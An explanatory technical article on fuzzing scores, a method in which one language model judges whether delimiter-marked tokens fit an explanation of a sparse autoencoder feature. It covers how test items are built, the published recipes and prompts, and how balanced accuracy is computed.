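# Fuzzing scores: testing whether a feature explanation identifies the tokens that activate the feature

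## What the test is for and where it came from

A fuzzing score measures how well a short explanation identifies the tokens that activate one internal component of a language model. A second language model reads the explanation and a series of passages in which some tokens are marked with delimiters. For each passage, it answers whether the delimiters mark the right tokens. The score is how often those answers match the component's recorded behaviour, averaged so that guessing scores 0.5. Researchers use it because there can be millions of components, too many for people to check every explanation by hand.

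### Features and their explanations

A language model builds a long list of numbers for each token in a text and revises it from layer to layer. The list also carries information from earlier tokens, so the word "return" leads to different numbers in a tax form and in a travel diary. Early attempts to interpret these numbers looked at single neurons, the individual units of a layer. But a neuron usually fires in diverse and seemingly unrelated contexts, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

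A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to untangle this mixture. It has one hidden layer, several times wider than the list it takes in, and learns to reproduce that list while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 16,000 to 262,000 hidden units, of which fewer than 60 were typically non-zero at once. Each hidden unit is a feature (some papers say "latent"). Its value at a token is its activation there, and the feature is active on that token when its activation is above zero. A feature may stay at zero for thousands of tokens, become active on one word, and return to zero on the next.

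The autoencoder's features come without labels. To find out what each feature responds to, Paulo and colleagues ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where the feature was active. For each feature, they drew 40 activating contexts, which are short windows of text (32 tokens here) with the feature active on at least one token. They gave these to an explainer, a language model that writes the explanation (here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct). They showed each window in full, with the active tokens between delimiters and their activation strengths listed underneath, and instructed the explainer to describe the common pattern concisely. At their prices, this step costs about $200 for a million features.

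One feature from their paper activates in passages containing "return", "go back" and "retreat". The explainer described it as responding to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often in the sense of return or reversal.

That explanation contains two claims. The claim about contexts is that the feature is active in passages where somebody or something goes back, reverses or shifts. The claim about tokens is that, within such a passage, the feature is active only on the words that express the movement. In "The climbers had to retreat before noon", it should be active on "retreat" but not on "climbers" or "noon". An explanation can get one claim right and miss the other. "Stories about failed expeditions" fits the sentence about the climbers but gives no reason to choose "retreat" over "climbers". "Verbs of motion" fits the right word, but it also fits "walk" and "drive"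 in many passages where the feature is at zero.

### Simulation, the earlier test

The older way to test an explanation token by token is simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced for neurons. A language model reads the explanation and a text, and predicts for every token how strongly the neuron will activate. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out over all tokens of all the test passages pooled together, which in slightly simpler notation is

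$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and the bars stand for averages over all the tokens.

Suppose "The climbers had to retreat" is five tokens long and the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 have a correlation of 1 with the real activations, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the simulator also predicts 5 on "climbers", the correlation drops to 0.61. The test therefore penalises an explanation that leads the simulator to the wrong word, even in a passage where the feature does activate.

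OpenAI announced the work under the same title and released GPT-4's explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. A little over 1,000 of the explanations scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also acknowledged that the procedure was "quite compute intensive".

Sparse autoencoders made the expense a bigger problem because they multiply the number of things to explain. For 100 contexts per feature, Paulo and colleagues count about 19,600 input tokens for fuzzing and about 105,000 for the cheaper form of simulation, which gets predictions for a whole passage at once. This form needs the probabilities that the simulating model assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not expose. Without them, a researcher has to predict one token at a time, at roughly 30 times the cost of fuzzing. These estimates leave out the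 savings from caching repeated prompt text, which makes up most of the input for both methods. If that text were free, the gap between fuzzing and the cheaper simulation would shrink from about fivefold to about threefold.

Paulo and colleagues also had a principled reason for dropping the numerical predictions. A feature's activation is zero almost everywhere, so a predictor with only two outputs, zero and the feature's average non-zero activation, would already capture most of the variation. If that is right, asking for a yes or no loses little information. However, a yes/no test gives no extra credit to an explanation that correctly separates strong activations from weak ones.

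EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind fuzzing, raised a different objection to simulation in July 2024. Its example was a feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the explanation "the word stop", a simulator could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The objection is fair, but EleutherAI acknowledged that it applies to yes/no tests too. Passages picked at random seldom contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, so they seldom show that the explanation is too broad.

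### Detection and fuzzing

Detection and fuzzing both give the explanation to a scorer, a language model that labels test items one by one as yes or no, but they differ in the input the scorer receives.

| Test | What the scorer sees | What it has to decide | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The climbers had to retreat before noon. | Does the feature occur in this text? | Yes |
| Fuzzing, correctly marked item | The climbers had to «retreat» before noon. | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? | Yes |
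| Fuzzing, wrongly marked item | The «climbers» had to retreat before noon. | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? | No |

A mark is a pair of delimiters around a token, used to claim that the feature is active there. Detection uses no marks, so an item whose right answer is "no" requires a different text on which the feature stays at zero, such as a line about frozen pizzas. The detection score therefore measures how well the scorer separates activating from non-activating contexts, and the scorer never has to identify the word responsible. Paulo and colleagues call detection more "forgiving" than simulation for this reason.

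Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the tokens that activate a feature. The fuzzing score measures how well a scorer, given the explanation, separates correctly marked items from wrongly marked ones. In the table, the wrong mark is in a sentence where the feature is active, as in EleutherAI's first version of the test. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, describes placing random marks in non-activating contexts instead. A scorer given only "failed expeditions" as the explanation would have no basis for accepting one marking of the sentence about the climbers and rejecting the other.

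Fuzzing is still less demanding than simulation, because the scorer only has to accept or reject a proposed location, whereas a simulator has to find the location among all the tokens in the passage. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, had a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from marked non-links, while the simulator had to work out which part of the address the feature was active on.

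### Balanced accuracy

Each of the scorer's answers falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented for illustration, but the totals of 50 correctly marked and 20 wrongly marked items come from EleutherAI's first fuzzing test.

| | Scorer answers yes | Scorer answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked item (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Wrongly marked item (20) | 6 false positives | 14 true negatives |

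Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates, the share of positives that the scorer accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{50} + \frac{14}{20}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.70) = 0.75$$

For detection the formula is the same, with activating contexts as the positives and non-activating contexts as the negatives.

Plain accuracy would mislead here because there are more correctly marked items than wrongly marked ones. A scorer that answered yes to everything would be right on 50 of the 70 items, or 71 per cent, without using the explanation. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the mean of the rate at which it accepts correctly marked items (1) and the rate at which it rejects wrongly marked ones (0). But balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a scorer makes. A scorer that accepts every correctly marked item and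 rejects half of the wrongly marked ones gets 0.75, and so does one that accepts half of the correctly marked items and rejects all of the wrongly marked ones. Judging a run therefore requires both rates as well as their mean.

When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer explanations unrelated to the features, the median fuzzing score was 0.51, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.57. For the explanations their pipeline wrote for a 131,000-feature autoencoder, the median was 0.76, and the middle half lay between 0.67 and 0.86. An individual explanation that scores 0.56 is therefore hard to tell apart from one unrelated to its feature.

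Some studies use the same procedure but report a different statistic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports the fuzzing score as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrongly marked one. Chance is 0.5 for both AUC and balanced accuracy, but a score of 0.8 means something different for each, so comparing studies requires knowing which statistic each one used.

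### From a blog post to a standard tool

EleutherAI published detection and fuzzing together on 30 July 2024, in a post by Caden Juang, Gonçalo Paulo, Jacob Drori and Nora Belrose, along with a code library called sae-auto-interp. The name "fuzzing" comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program malformed or random input to find where it breaks. In this test, the researchers corrupt the marks. If the scorer cannot spot the corruption, that suggests the explanation is weak. According to the post, interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

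The full paper followed as a preprint in October 2024, and Paulo and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It introduced five new scoring methods, including detection and fuzzing, and came with a successor library, delphi. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls delphi "the current standard" for labelling the features of sparse autoencoders. The example command in the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, computes only the detection score, so users who want a fuzzing score have to change it.

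Neuronpedia also runs the test and stores the results. Its page for the score, listed as "eleuther_fuzz", gives the formula as balanced accuracy. Chen found many stored runs for only one autoencoder, which was trained on a layer of GPT-2 small, and drew 500 of its features at random. Those features had 1,001 runs: 500 from February 2025 scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash, 500 from March 2025 scored by Llama 3.1 70B, and one scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another 27 runs, on 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, date from August 2025 to March 2026.

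According to Chen, Neuronpedia's server still uses a fork of sae-auto-interp, while EleutherAI has moved on to delphi. The two programs use different rules to cut the text windows and place the wrong marks, so a fuzzing score from Neuronpedia and one from a new delphi run are based on different kinds of test items.

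## Choosing the contexts and marking the tokens

Neuronpedia and delphi build different test items but follow the same steps. Each records the feature's activations over a large corpus, picks passages in which the feature is active, cuts them into short windows and marks the active tokens. It then makes the wrongly marked items and shuffles all the items together. The main choice in these steps is where the wrongly marked items come from.

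### Recording the activations

The corpus has to be large because many features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues split their 10 million tokens into texts of 256 tokens. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 30 per cent of the features were active at most 200 times, and 15 per cent were never active. Their test requires 140 activating contexts per feature, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the scorer. A feature with 200 active tokens may have fewer, since several of those tokens can fall in the same context.

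Many of the inactive features became active with longer texts or a different corpus. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5 per cent of features were never active. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the training data, only 1 per cent were never active, even at 256 tokens. The choice of corpus hardly affected the scores of features that did activate, with a median detection score of 0.74 on the original corpus and 0.76 on the Pile. The corpus therefore mainly determines which features the test covers. Average scores exclude features that activated too rarely to test, and studies with different corpora exclude different features.

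The start of each text also needs care because many language models are designed to receive a special token there and compute unusually large values at the first position. Chen recomputed the activations for GPT-2 passages stored on Neuronpedia and found that their median correlation with the stored activations was 0.98 with the special token and 0.08 without it. The correlation was low without the token because the first real word took the first position and received most of the autoencoder's total activation. A test set built from activations recorded this way would have marks on opening words for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Paulo and colleagues began every text with the special token and, for the Gemma models, discarded the activations on it.

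For common features, the difficulty is storage. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, kept at most 384 texts per feature and dropped some at random whenever a feature exceeded the limit. They could therefore keep processing text until the rare features had enough examples, without storing ever more passages for the common ones.

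### Picking the activating contexts

A purely random sample of text would contain too few active tokens to test most features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A hundred random windows of 32 tokens, or 3,200 tokens in total, would contain 0.32 active tokens on average. If the active tokens were scattered independently, the sample would contain none about 73 per cent of the time. In those cases, the share of positives that the scorer accepts would be undefined, and so would balanced accuracy.

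Zhang and Wang direct this objection at yes/no tests in general. It doesn't apply to fuzzing as researchers run it, because they choose the activating contexts deliberately. They usually sort a feature's activating contexts by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and draw the same number from each. EleutherAI drew seven per decile in 2024, and Paulo and colleagues drew ten.

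Drawing test contexts from every decile exposes explanations that fit only the strongest activations. A test that used only the strongest contexts would miss this problem. One feature in the paper by Paulo and colleagues responds to "buffer" in the sense of something that separates or protects, but also to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. An explanation written from the strongest examples alone described only the first sense and had a fuzzing score of 0.80. An explanation written from examples across the whole range mentioned all three and scored 0.95.

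The case for leaving out the weakest contexts is that they may not reflect the feature's main meaning. EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller autoencoders, and are harder to score. Kurochkin and colleagues used only contexts above the median activation, both to write explanations and to test them. This probably makes the test easier, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from all ten deciles. It also means an explanation can score well without covering the weaker half of the feature's activity.

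The test contexts should also differ from those the explainer saw. Otherwise an explanation can score well by describing a few memorable examples. Chen found that a recent revision of delphi does not fully separate the two sets. It resets its random number generator to the same starting value before each draw, so 10 of the 50 test contexts for every feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt. Anyone running delphi can check for this by comparing the two lists of contexts before scoring.

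### Cutting the windows

The scorer sees a short window from each text. Paulo and colleagues used 32 tokens and Kurochkin and colleagues 31. The runs stored on Neuronpedia use 17 tokens for GPT-2 features and 127 for the newer Gemma ones. Short windows let the scorer see more examples for the same price. But the language model could use up to 255 earlier tokens when it computed the activation, while the scorer may have fewer than 20. If a feature responds to "return" only in tax documents, and the word "tax" is 60 tokens back, a correct explanation will look wrong to the scorer.

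Paulo and colleagues varied the length of the contexts and found no significant change in the scores. This is reassuring for typical features, but a small group of features that depend on distant text would barely affect a median. They expected their pipeline to miss features that are active over longer stretches of text and left those for future work.

The program can cut the text into consecutive blocks, so that the active token can be anywhere in the window, or it can centre the window on an activation. Kurochkin and colleagues took the 15 tokens on either side of each activation. Centring guarantees some context before and after the active word, whereas a block may start with it. But centring repeatedly puts the correct mark in the same place, which a scorer could exploit without reading the explanation. It can also produce overlapping windows when a feature is active several times in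 one passage, which is almost like counting the same item twice.

Delphi has a setting for this called center_examples, but Chen found that it works backwards in the current code. Setting it to True, the default, gives uncentred windows, and setting it to False centres them.

### Marking the active tokens

The simplest rule is to mark every token on which the feature's activation is above zero. Neighbouring active tokens share delimiters, so a phrase such as "tight end" gets one pair around both words.

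This rule can give marks to words that are barely active. Suppose the feature for going back has these activations in one sentence (the numbers are invented):

| Token | We | should | circle | back | to | the | budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marking every non-zero token gives "We should «circle back to» the budget". The alternative is a marking threshold, a minimum activation set as a share of the highest activation in the window. According to Chen's reading of its code, Neuronpedia's program marks tokens at or above 0.3 of the maximum. Here the cut-off is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so "to" is no longer marked and the item becomes "We should «circle back» to the budget". Because the threshold depends on the window's maximum, a window where the feature is only weakly active still gets at least one mark.

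The choice matters because Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the scorer to accept an item only if every marked token fits the explanation. One stray mark on a function word can therefore make the scorer reject a correctly marked item, and the risk grows with the number of marks. If a scorer had a 95 per cent chance of accepting each correct mark, independently of the others, it would accept 90 per cent of items with two marks but only 63 per cent of items with nine. Real judgements aren't independent, since neighbouring marks often belong to one phrase, but extra marks still make rejection more likely. The threshold considerably reduces the number of marks. In the GPT-2 runs that Chen examined, correctly marked items had an average of 1.9 marks and about 3.6 active tokens. In the longer Gemma windows, they had an average of 9.2 marks and 19.9 active tokens.

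In 2024, EleutherAI described an optional threshold for the examples shown to the explainer, to help with features that are active on many tokens. The same reasoning applies to the scorer's items, but a threshold can also remove an informative mark. In an example from Kurochkin and colleagues, the feature is active on "said in an" in the phrase "city spokesman Tyler Gamble said in an email", with activations of 2.92 on "said", 12.81 on "in" and 14.91 on "an". A threshold of 0.3 would set the cut-off at 4.47 and remove the mark from "said", the only one of the three words that expresses the speech attribution in the feature's explanation.

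Because of the threshold, a token can be unmarked even though the feature is active on it, like "to" in the sentence about the budget. A program that treated every unmarked token as inactive could put a wrong mark on "to", and the scorer would lose credit for accepting a token on which the feature is active. Wrong marks should therefore go only on tokens where the activation is zero.

### Making the wrongly marked items

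A wrongly marked item is either an activating context with the marks moved to inactive tokens or a non-activating context with marks on random tokens. In a non-activating context, the feature is zero on every token. Some test sets include both kinds of item.

Moving the marks within an activating context keeps the topic the same for correctly and wrongly marked items. The scorer can't tell them apart by topic, so its answer has to depend on the marked words. This makes it the most direct test of whether an explanation identifies the active tokens. It also needs no extra text, and EleutherAI hoped that fuzzing would become an efficient way to turn activating text into counterexamples.

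Scorers may be bad at rejecting wrongly marked examples. When EleutherAI's researchers looked through individual features in 2024, they reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard, which concerned them because the wrong marks were on random words and ought to be easy to reject. The scorer was Llama 3 70B, and their post gives no rejection rate, so this is weak evidence of how a stronger model would do now. Still, a low score on such examples can be due to the scorer as well as the explanation.

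One reason to include non-activating contexts is that a feature is at zero in nearly all text, so a good explanation should also help the scorer recognise passages where the feature is absent. However, the scorer can reject these items because either the topic or the marked word is wrong, so an explanation that describes only the overall context can score well without identifying any token.

Random non-activating contexts also rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad, as in EleutherAI's example of "stop". This is even rarer in fuzzing, because a word that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature has to be marked as well as present. For the explanation "verbs of motion", the mark would have to fall on a word such as "walk" or "drive". If one token in 32 is a verb of motion and each item has one random mark, the mark will fall on a verb of motion in only about 3 items in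 100.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make harder items:

- EleutherAI suggested replacing the active word with a synonym on which the feature is inactive, to check whether the explanation is precise about the words.
- It also suggested having a language model rewrite the surrounding text while the marked word stays in place, to check whether the explanation depends too much on context.
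- Paulo and colleagues suggested taking counterexamples from similar features, meaning those whose directions in the autoencoder's output are close to the direction of the feature under test.
- Kurochkin and colleagues suggested looking for passages that contain a feature's usual words but don't activate it.

The last idea would supply the "walk" and "drive" items that random sampling misses. All four were proposals for later work on test items, and common fuzzing recipes still mark tokens at random.

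The number of wrong marks also affects how hard the scorer's task is. Suppose the explanation is "nouns" and a quarter of all tokens are nouns. With one random mark per item, a quarter of the wrongly marked items will have it on a noun, and the scorer will have no reason to reject them. With three marks, all three fall on nouns in only about 1.6 per cent of items (0.25³), so extra wrong marks make a vague explanation look better. The number of marks in wrongly marked items should therefore match the number in correctly marked items as closely as possible. Otherwise, the scorer could also learn to answer from the count alone.

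EleutherAI set the number of marks in wrongly marked items to the average number of marks across all examples. According to the settings page for Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, random tokens are marked in the same proportion as in activating contexts. In the code that Chen examined, the number of wrong marks is the average number of active tokens, rounded up. The wrongly marked items end up with more marks than the correctly marked ones, because the threshold removes marks from the weaker tokens in the correctly marked items.

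### A small set built by hand

The set below uses the feature for going back, with invented sentences and activations. The marking threshold is 0.3 of the maximum activation in each window.

| Item | Text shown to the scorer | Active tokens | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correctly marked | The climbers had to «retreat» before noon. | retreat 8 | Yes |
| 2. Correctly marked | We should «circle back» to the budget. | circle 2, back 5, to 1 | Yes |
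| 3. Correctly marked | Sales will «return» to normal by June. | return 3, to 0.6 | Yes |
| 4. Wrongly marked, activating context | The «army» turned back at the river. | turned 4, back 6 | No |
| 5. Wrongly marked, non-activating context | Frozen «pizzas» are on sale this week. | none | No |

The three correctly marked items have four marked tokens in total, an average of 1.33, which rounds to 1, so each of the last two items gets one wrong mark. Neuronpedia's rule would count the six active tokens instead, an average of 2, so each would get two wrong marks.

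The sentence in item 4 is about turning back, which fits the explanation, so the scorer has to reject it based on the marked word, "army", which is not a word for movement or change. The scorer can reject item 5 from its topic alone, since frozen food has nothing to do with the explanation.

The random draw for item 4 could also have selected "at". The explanation from the earlier example covers prepositions as well as verbs, so a scorer might reasonably accept that mark. That answer would rightly count as an error, because the feature's activation on "at" is zero and the explanation is too vague about which prepositions it covers.

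The last step is to shuffle the items, so that the scorer doesn't see all the correctly marked ones first. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five shuffled items at a time, and Kurochkin and colleagues up to eight. Saving each item's kind, its decile and the exact positions of its marks before shuffling lets a researcher later work out how often the scorer rejected each kind of wrongly marked item. Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code and infer which version of the code had produced them.

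### The recipes in use

The table compares the main published recipes. Neuronpedia appears twice because its stored runs differ from its stated settings.

| Recipe | Correctly marked items | Wrongly marked items |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 post | 50, five from each decile | 20, two from each decile: activating contexts with marks on inactive tokens |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | 100, ten from each decile, in 32-token windows | 100, apparently non-activating contexts with marks |
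| Neuronpedia, stated settings | 100, ten from each of ten quantiles | 100 non-activating contexts with random marks |
| Neuronpedia, stored GPT-2 runs as described by Chen | 20, in 17-token windows, with marks from 0.3 of the maximum | 5 non-activating contexts with random marks |
| Delphi, "default" setting | Number set by the user | Non-activating contexts with marks |
| Delphi, "active" setting | Number set by the user | Activating contexts with marks on inactive tokens |
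| Kurochkin and colleagues, 2025 | Half of the items, in 31-token windows above the median activation | A quarter activating contexts with wrong marks, a quarter non-activating contexts with random marks |

The table's entry for Paulo and colleagues is partly inferred. They report scoring each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, but their description of fuzzing doesn't specify where the wrong marks go. The software released with the paper, EleutherAI's delphi, supports the reading in the table. A setting documented in its code, fuzz_type, puts the wrong marks on non-activating examples by default, and the sample code on its documentation page also passes non-activating contexts to the scorer. If this reading is right, EleutherAI's method changed between the 2024 post and the 2025 paper, and the two "fuzzing scores" measure somewhat different things. A user who wants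 the original version has to choose the "active" setting.

Neuronpedia's stored runs use only five wrongly marked items each. Balanced accuracy gives these items half the weight, so changing the answer on one of them moves the score by 0.1, for example from 0.75 to 0.85. With 100 wrongly marked items, one changed answer would move the score by 0.005.

Kurochkin and colleagues' mixture of activating and non-activating contexts tests whether an explanation identifies the right word and whether it rules out unsuitable passages, but it combines both results in one score. Two explanations can have the same score even if one fails on the activating contexts and the other on the non-activating ones, so a mixed set is most useful when the researcher reports the rejection rate for each kind of context separately.

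### A prompt that doesn't match the items

In the fuzzing prompt printed by Paulo and colleagues, the scorer reads that it will see "a few examples of text that contain this feature" and that some examples may have wrong marks. The first statement is accurate for EleutherAI's 2024 recipe, since all 70 items come from activating contexts, but it is false for half the items in a set with 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. Kurochkin and colleagues used a modified version of the same prompts. If they kept the statement, it was false for a quarter of their items.

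The worked examples in the prompt also fit the older recipe. Their explanation is about positions in American football, and all five sample texts mention football positions. Two of the samples are wrongly marked. One has marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches. The other has a correct mark on "defensive" and a wrong one on "to the", which shows the scorer that one bad mark is enough to reject an item. Unlike the passage about frozen pizzas, none of the samples is an unrelated text with random marks.

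A scorer that took the prompt literally would assume every passage contains the feature and judge only the marked words, while one that ignored the sentence could also reject an item because its topic was wrong. Two models could therefore score the same non-activating items by different criteria. Anyone using such items should change the sentence to say that some texts may not contain the feature, and add an unrelated passage to the worked examples.

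## Asking the scorer and computing the score

The program shuffles the items and sends them to the scorer in small groups, each with the explanation and the same prompt. The scorer returns a 1 or a 0 for each item, and the program compares these with the correct answers. The prompt affects which items the scorer accepts, and the number of items limits the precision of the score.

### The published prompt

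The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues begins by telling the scorer that it is a meticulous linguistics researcher. It gives two examples of possible features, male pronouns and text with negative sentiment. The second is an odd choice for a test about individual tokens, because sentiment usually belongs to a whole passage.

The instructions then make four points:

- The delimiters enclose the parts of the text that strongly represent the feature.
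- The scorer must check every marked token: "An example is only correct if every marked token is representative of the feature".
- All the items in the group may be correct, or none, or some of them.
- The answer must be a Python list with a 1 for each correct item and a 0 for each incorrect one, and nothing else.

The third point matters because the groups are small. If a program shuffles 50 correctly and 20 wrongly marked items and cuts them into groups of five, about 17 per cent of the groups will contain no wrongly marked item. A scorer that always rejected at least one item per group would reject a correct item in each of those groups.

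The short answer format keeps token use low. Testing 100 items in groups of five takes 20 requests. By Paulo and colleagues' token counts, each request contains about 710 tokens of repeated instructions and worked examples, and about 270 tokens for the explanation and the five items. The answer takes about 12 tokens.

EleutherAI keeps the code for the paper on a separate branch of delphi and continues to change the main version. So anyone who reports a fuzzing score should save the prompt their copy of delphi sent.

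### What the football example may teach

Several worked examples follow the instructions. The one printed in the paper has the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." Its sample answer is [1,0,0,1,1].

| Item | Marked words | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "tight end" | 1 |
| 2 | "about", "men" | 0 |
| 3 | "defensive", "to the" | 0 |
| 4 | "running backs", "end" (in "Defensive end") | 1 |
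| 5 | "line", "tackle" (twice), "guard" | 1 |

Running backs and guards are not tight ends, so a scorer that read "specifically" literally would accept only the first item and answer [1,0,0,0,0]. The sample answer is right only if the first half of the explanation sets the criterion and the second half just adds emphasis.

A scorer may learn from the worked example to ignore the narrower part of an explanation. Suppose the explanation is "verbs of motion, specifically going back". The scorer would then accept a mark on "walk", even if the feature is always at zero there. This mistake would seldom reduce the score, because randomly placed marks rarely land on a word such as "walk". The same leniency would help on correctly marked items, because the scorer would accept the marks even when the explanation is narrower than the feature. The worked example therefore probably raises the scores of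 explanations that get the general category right and the details wrong.

The leniency has some merit because explainers often add a narrower clause based on a few memorable examples, and a scorer that enforced it strictly would reject many tokens on which the feature is active. But it also means that the score partly measures how readily the scorer corrects a faulty explanation. Paulo and colleagues don't report a test of the worked examples. A simple test would be to score the same items twice, deleting the words after "positions" from the sample explanation the second time, and compare how often the scorer accepts each kind of item.

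The corresponding example in their detection prompt uses the same explanation but different standards. Its sample answer marks a text about a defensive end as not matching the explanation and one about a tackle and a guard as matching. No consistent reading of the explanation gives both answers, so it is unclear how strictly the scorer should apply it.

### Three good marks and one doubtful one

Suppose the explanation is "words for going back or reversing direction" and the scorer receives this invented item:

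> The troops «retreated», «regrouped», «withdrew» again and «returned» to base.

The feature is active on all four marked words, so the right answer is 1. Three of them clearly fit the explanation, but "regrouped" is doubtful, since troops can regroup without going anywhere. If the scorer judges that "regrouped" doesn't fit, it must answer 0 under the every-token rule. The program then counts a false negative, just as it would if the scorer had rejected all four words.

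If the scorer has a 97 per cent chance of accepting each of the three clear marks and a 50 per cent chance of accepting "regrouped", and judges them independently, it will accept the item 46 per cent of the time (0.97³ × 0.5). Without the mark on "regrouped", it would accept the item 91 per cent of the time (0.97³).

The rule is meant to make scorers reject wrongly marked items such as the third one in the football example, where "defensive" fits and "to the" doesn't. A scorer that went by the majority of marks could accept such items. The rule makes scorers stricter on both kinds of item, so they reject more of the wrongly marked ones but also accept fewer of the correctly marked ones.

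Neuronpedia's stored runs are consistent with this. On 50 GPT-2 features that Chen examined, Llama 3.1 70B accepted about 69 per cent of the correctly marked items. Its balanced accuracy of 0.790 implies that it rejected about 89 per cent of the wrongly marked ones. Two Gemini models had the same imbalance, with acceptance rates of 76 and 79 per cent and implied rejection rates of about 92 per cent. The every-token rule is probably not the only cause, because the wrongly marked items in these runs come from unrelated texts, which alone makes them easy to reject.

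Because the scorer gives one digit per item, the answers don't show which mark caused a rejection. A researcher can find out by sending the item again with one mark at a time. Researchers can also score individual tokens instead of whole items, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does. The item about the troops would then count as three right answers and one wrong one.

### Answers the program can't read

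Language models don't always return a valid list. They may add a comment, leave out a bracket or give seven answers for eight items. A list that is too short is as useless as one the program can't parse, because it doesn't show which item the scorer skipped. If the scorer skipped the first item, the program matches every answer to the wrong item.

Kurochkin and colleagues discard the whole group in both cases. They also changed the prompt to stress that the list must have one entry per item. With up to 128 items per feature in groups of eight, each failure removes about 6 per cent of a full test set. These losses do little harm if failures are rare and random. But texts full of brackets, quotation marks or code are probably more likely to confuse the scorer, and discarding those groups would remove the hardest items for the features that respond to such text.

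Counting a missing answer as a 0 is worse. Suppose a scorer accepts 80 per cent of correctly marked items and rejects 70 per cent of wrongly marked ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If a tenth of its answers go missing at random and the program records them as 0, the acceptance rate falls to 72 per cent and the rejection rate rises to 73 per cent. Balanced accuracy falls to 0.725, though the scorer's judgement hasn't changed. Sending the group again avoids both problems, and reporting the number of failures lets readers judge how much any remaining ones affect the score.

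Neuronpedia's listed generation settings include a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 500 returned tokens. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. At 0.7, a scorer that gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.4 answers 0 about 36 per cent of the time, so two runs on the same items can differ. The 500-token limit is ample for a short list, but a model that writes out its reasoning first could reach it before giving an answer. Kurochkin and colleagues turned reasoning off for scoring to save money, but left it on when the same model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the explanations.

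Recomputing the score from the individual answers is also worthwhile. When Chen did this for the 1,001 stored GPT-2 runs, 112 of the recomputed scores differed from those displayed on Neuronpedia. The mean recomputed score was 0.838, and the mean displayed score was 0.845.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy is a weighted average of the acceptance rate for correctly marked items and the rejection rate for wrongly marked ones. The weights are the shares of the two kinds of item in the test set. With 50 correctly and 20 wrongly marked items,

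$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{50}{70}\,p_+ + \frac{20}{70}\,p_-$$

where $p_+$ is the acceptance rate and $p_-$ the rejection rate. Balanced accuracy gives each rate a weight of one half. The two statistics can rank scorers in opposite orders, as these invented results show:

| Scorer | Correctly marked items accepted | Wrongly marked items rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
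| Always answers yes | 50 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 48 of 50 | 8 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Even | 38 of 50 | 15 of 20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Strict | 30 of 50 | 19 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The strict scorer has the highest balanced accuracy but a lower plain accuracy than a scorer that ignores the explanation and always answers yes. The lenient scorer has the highest plain accuracy, because in that measure the correctly marked items together have two and a half times the weight of the wrongly marked ones.

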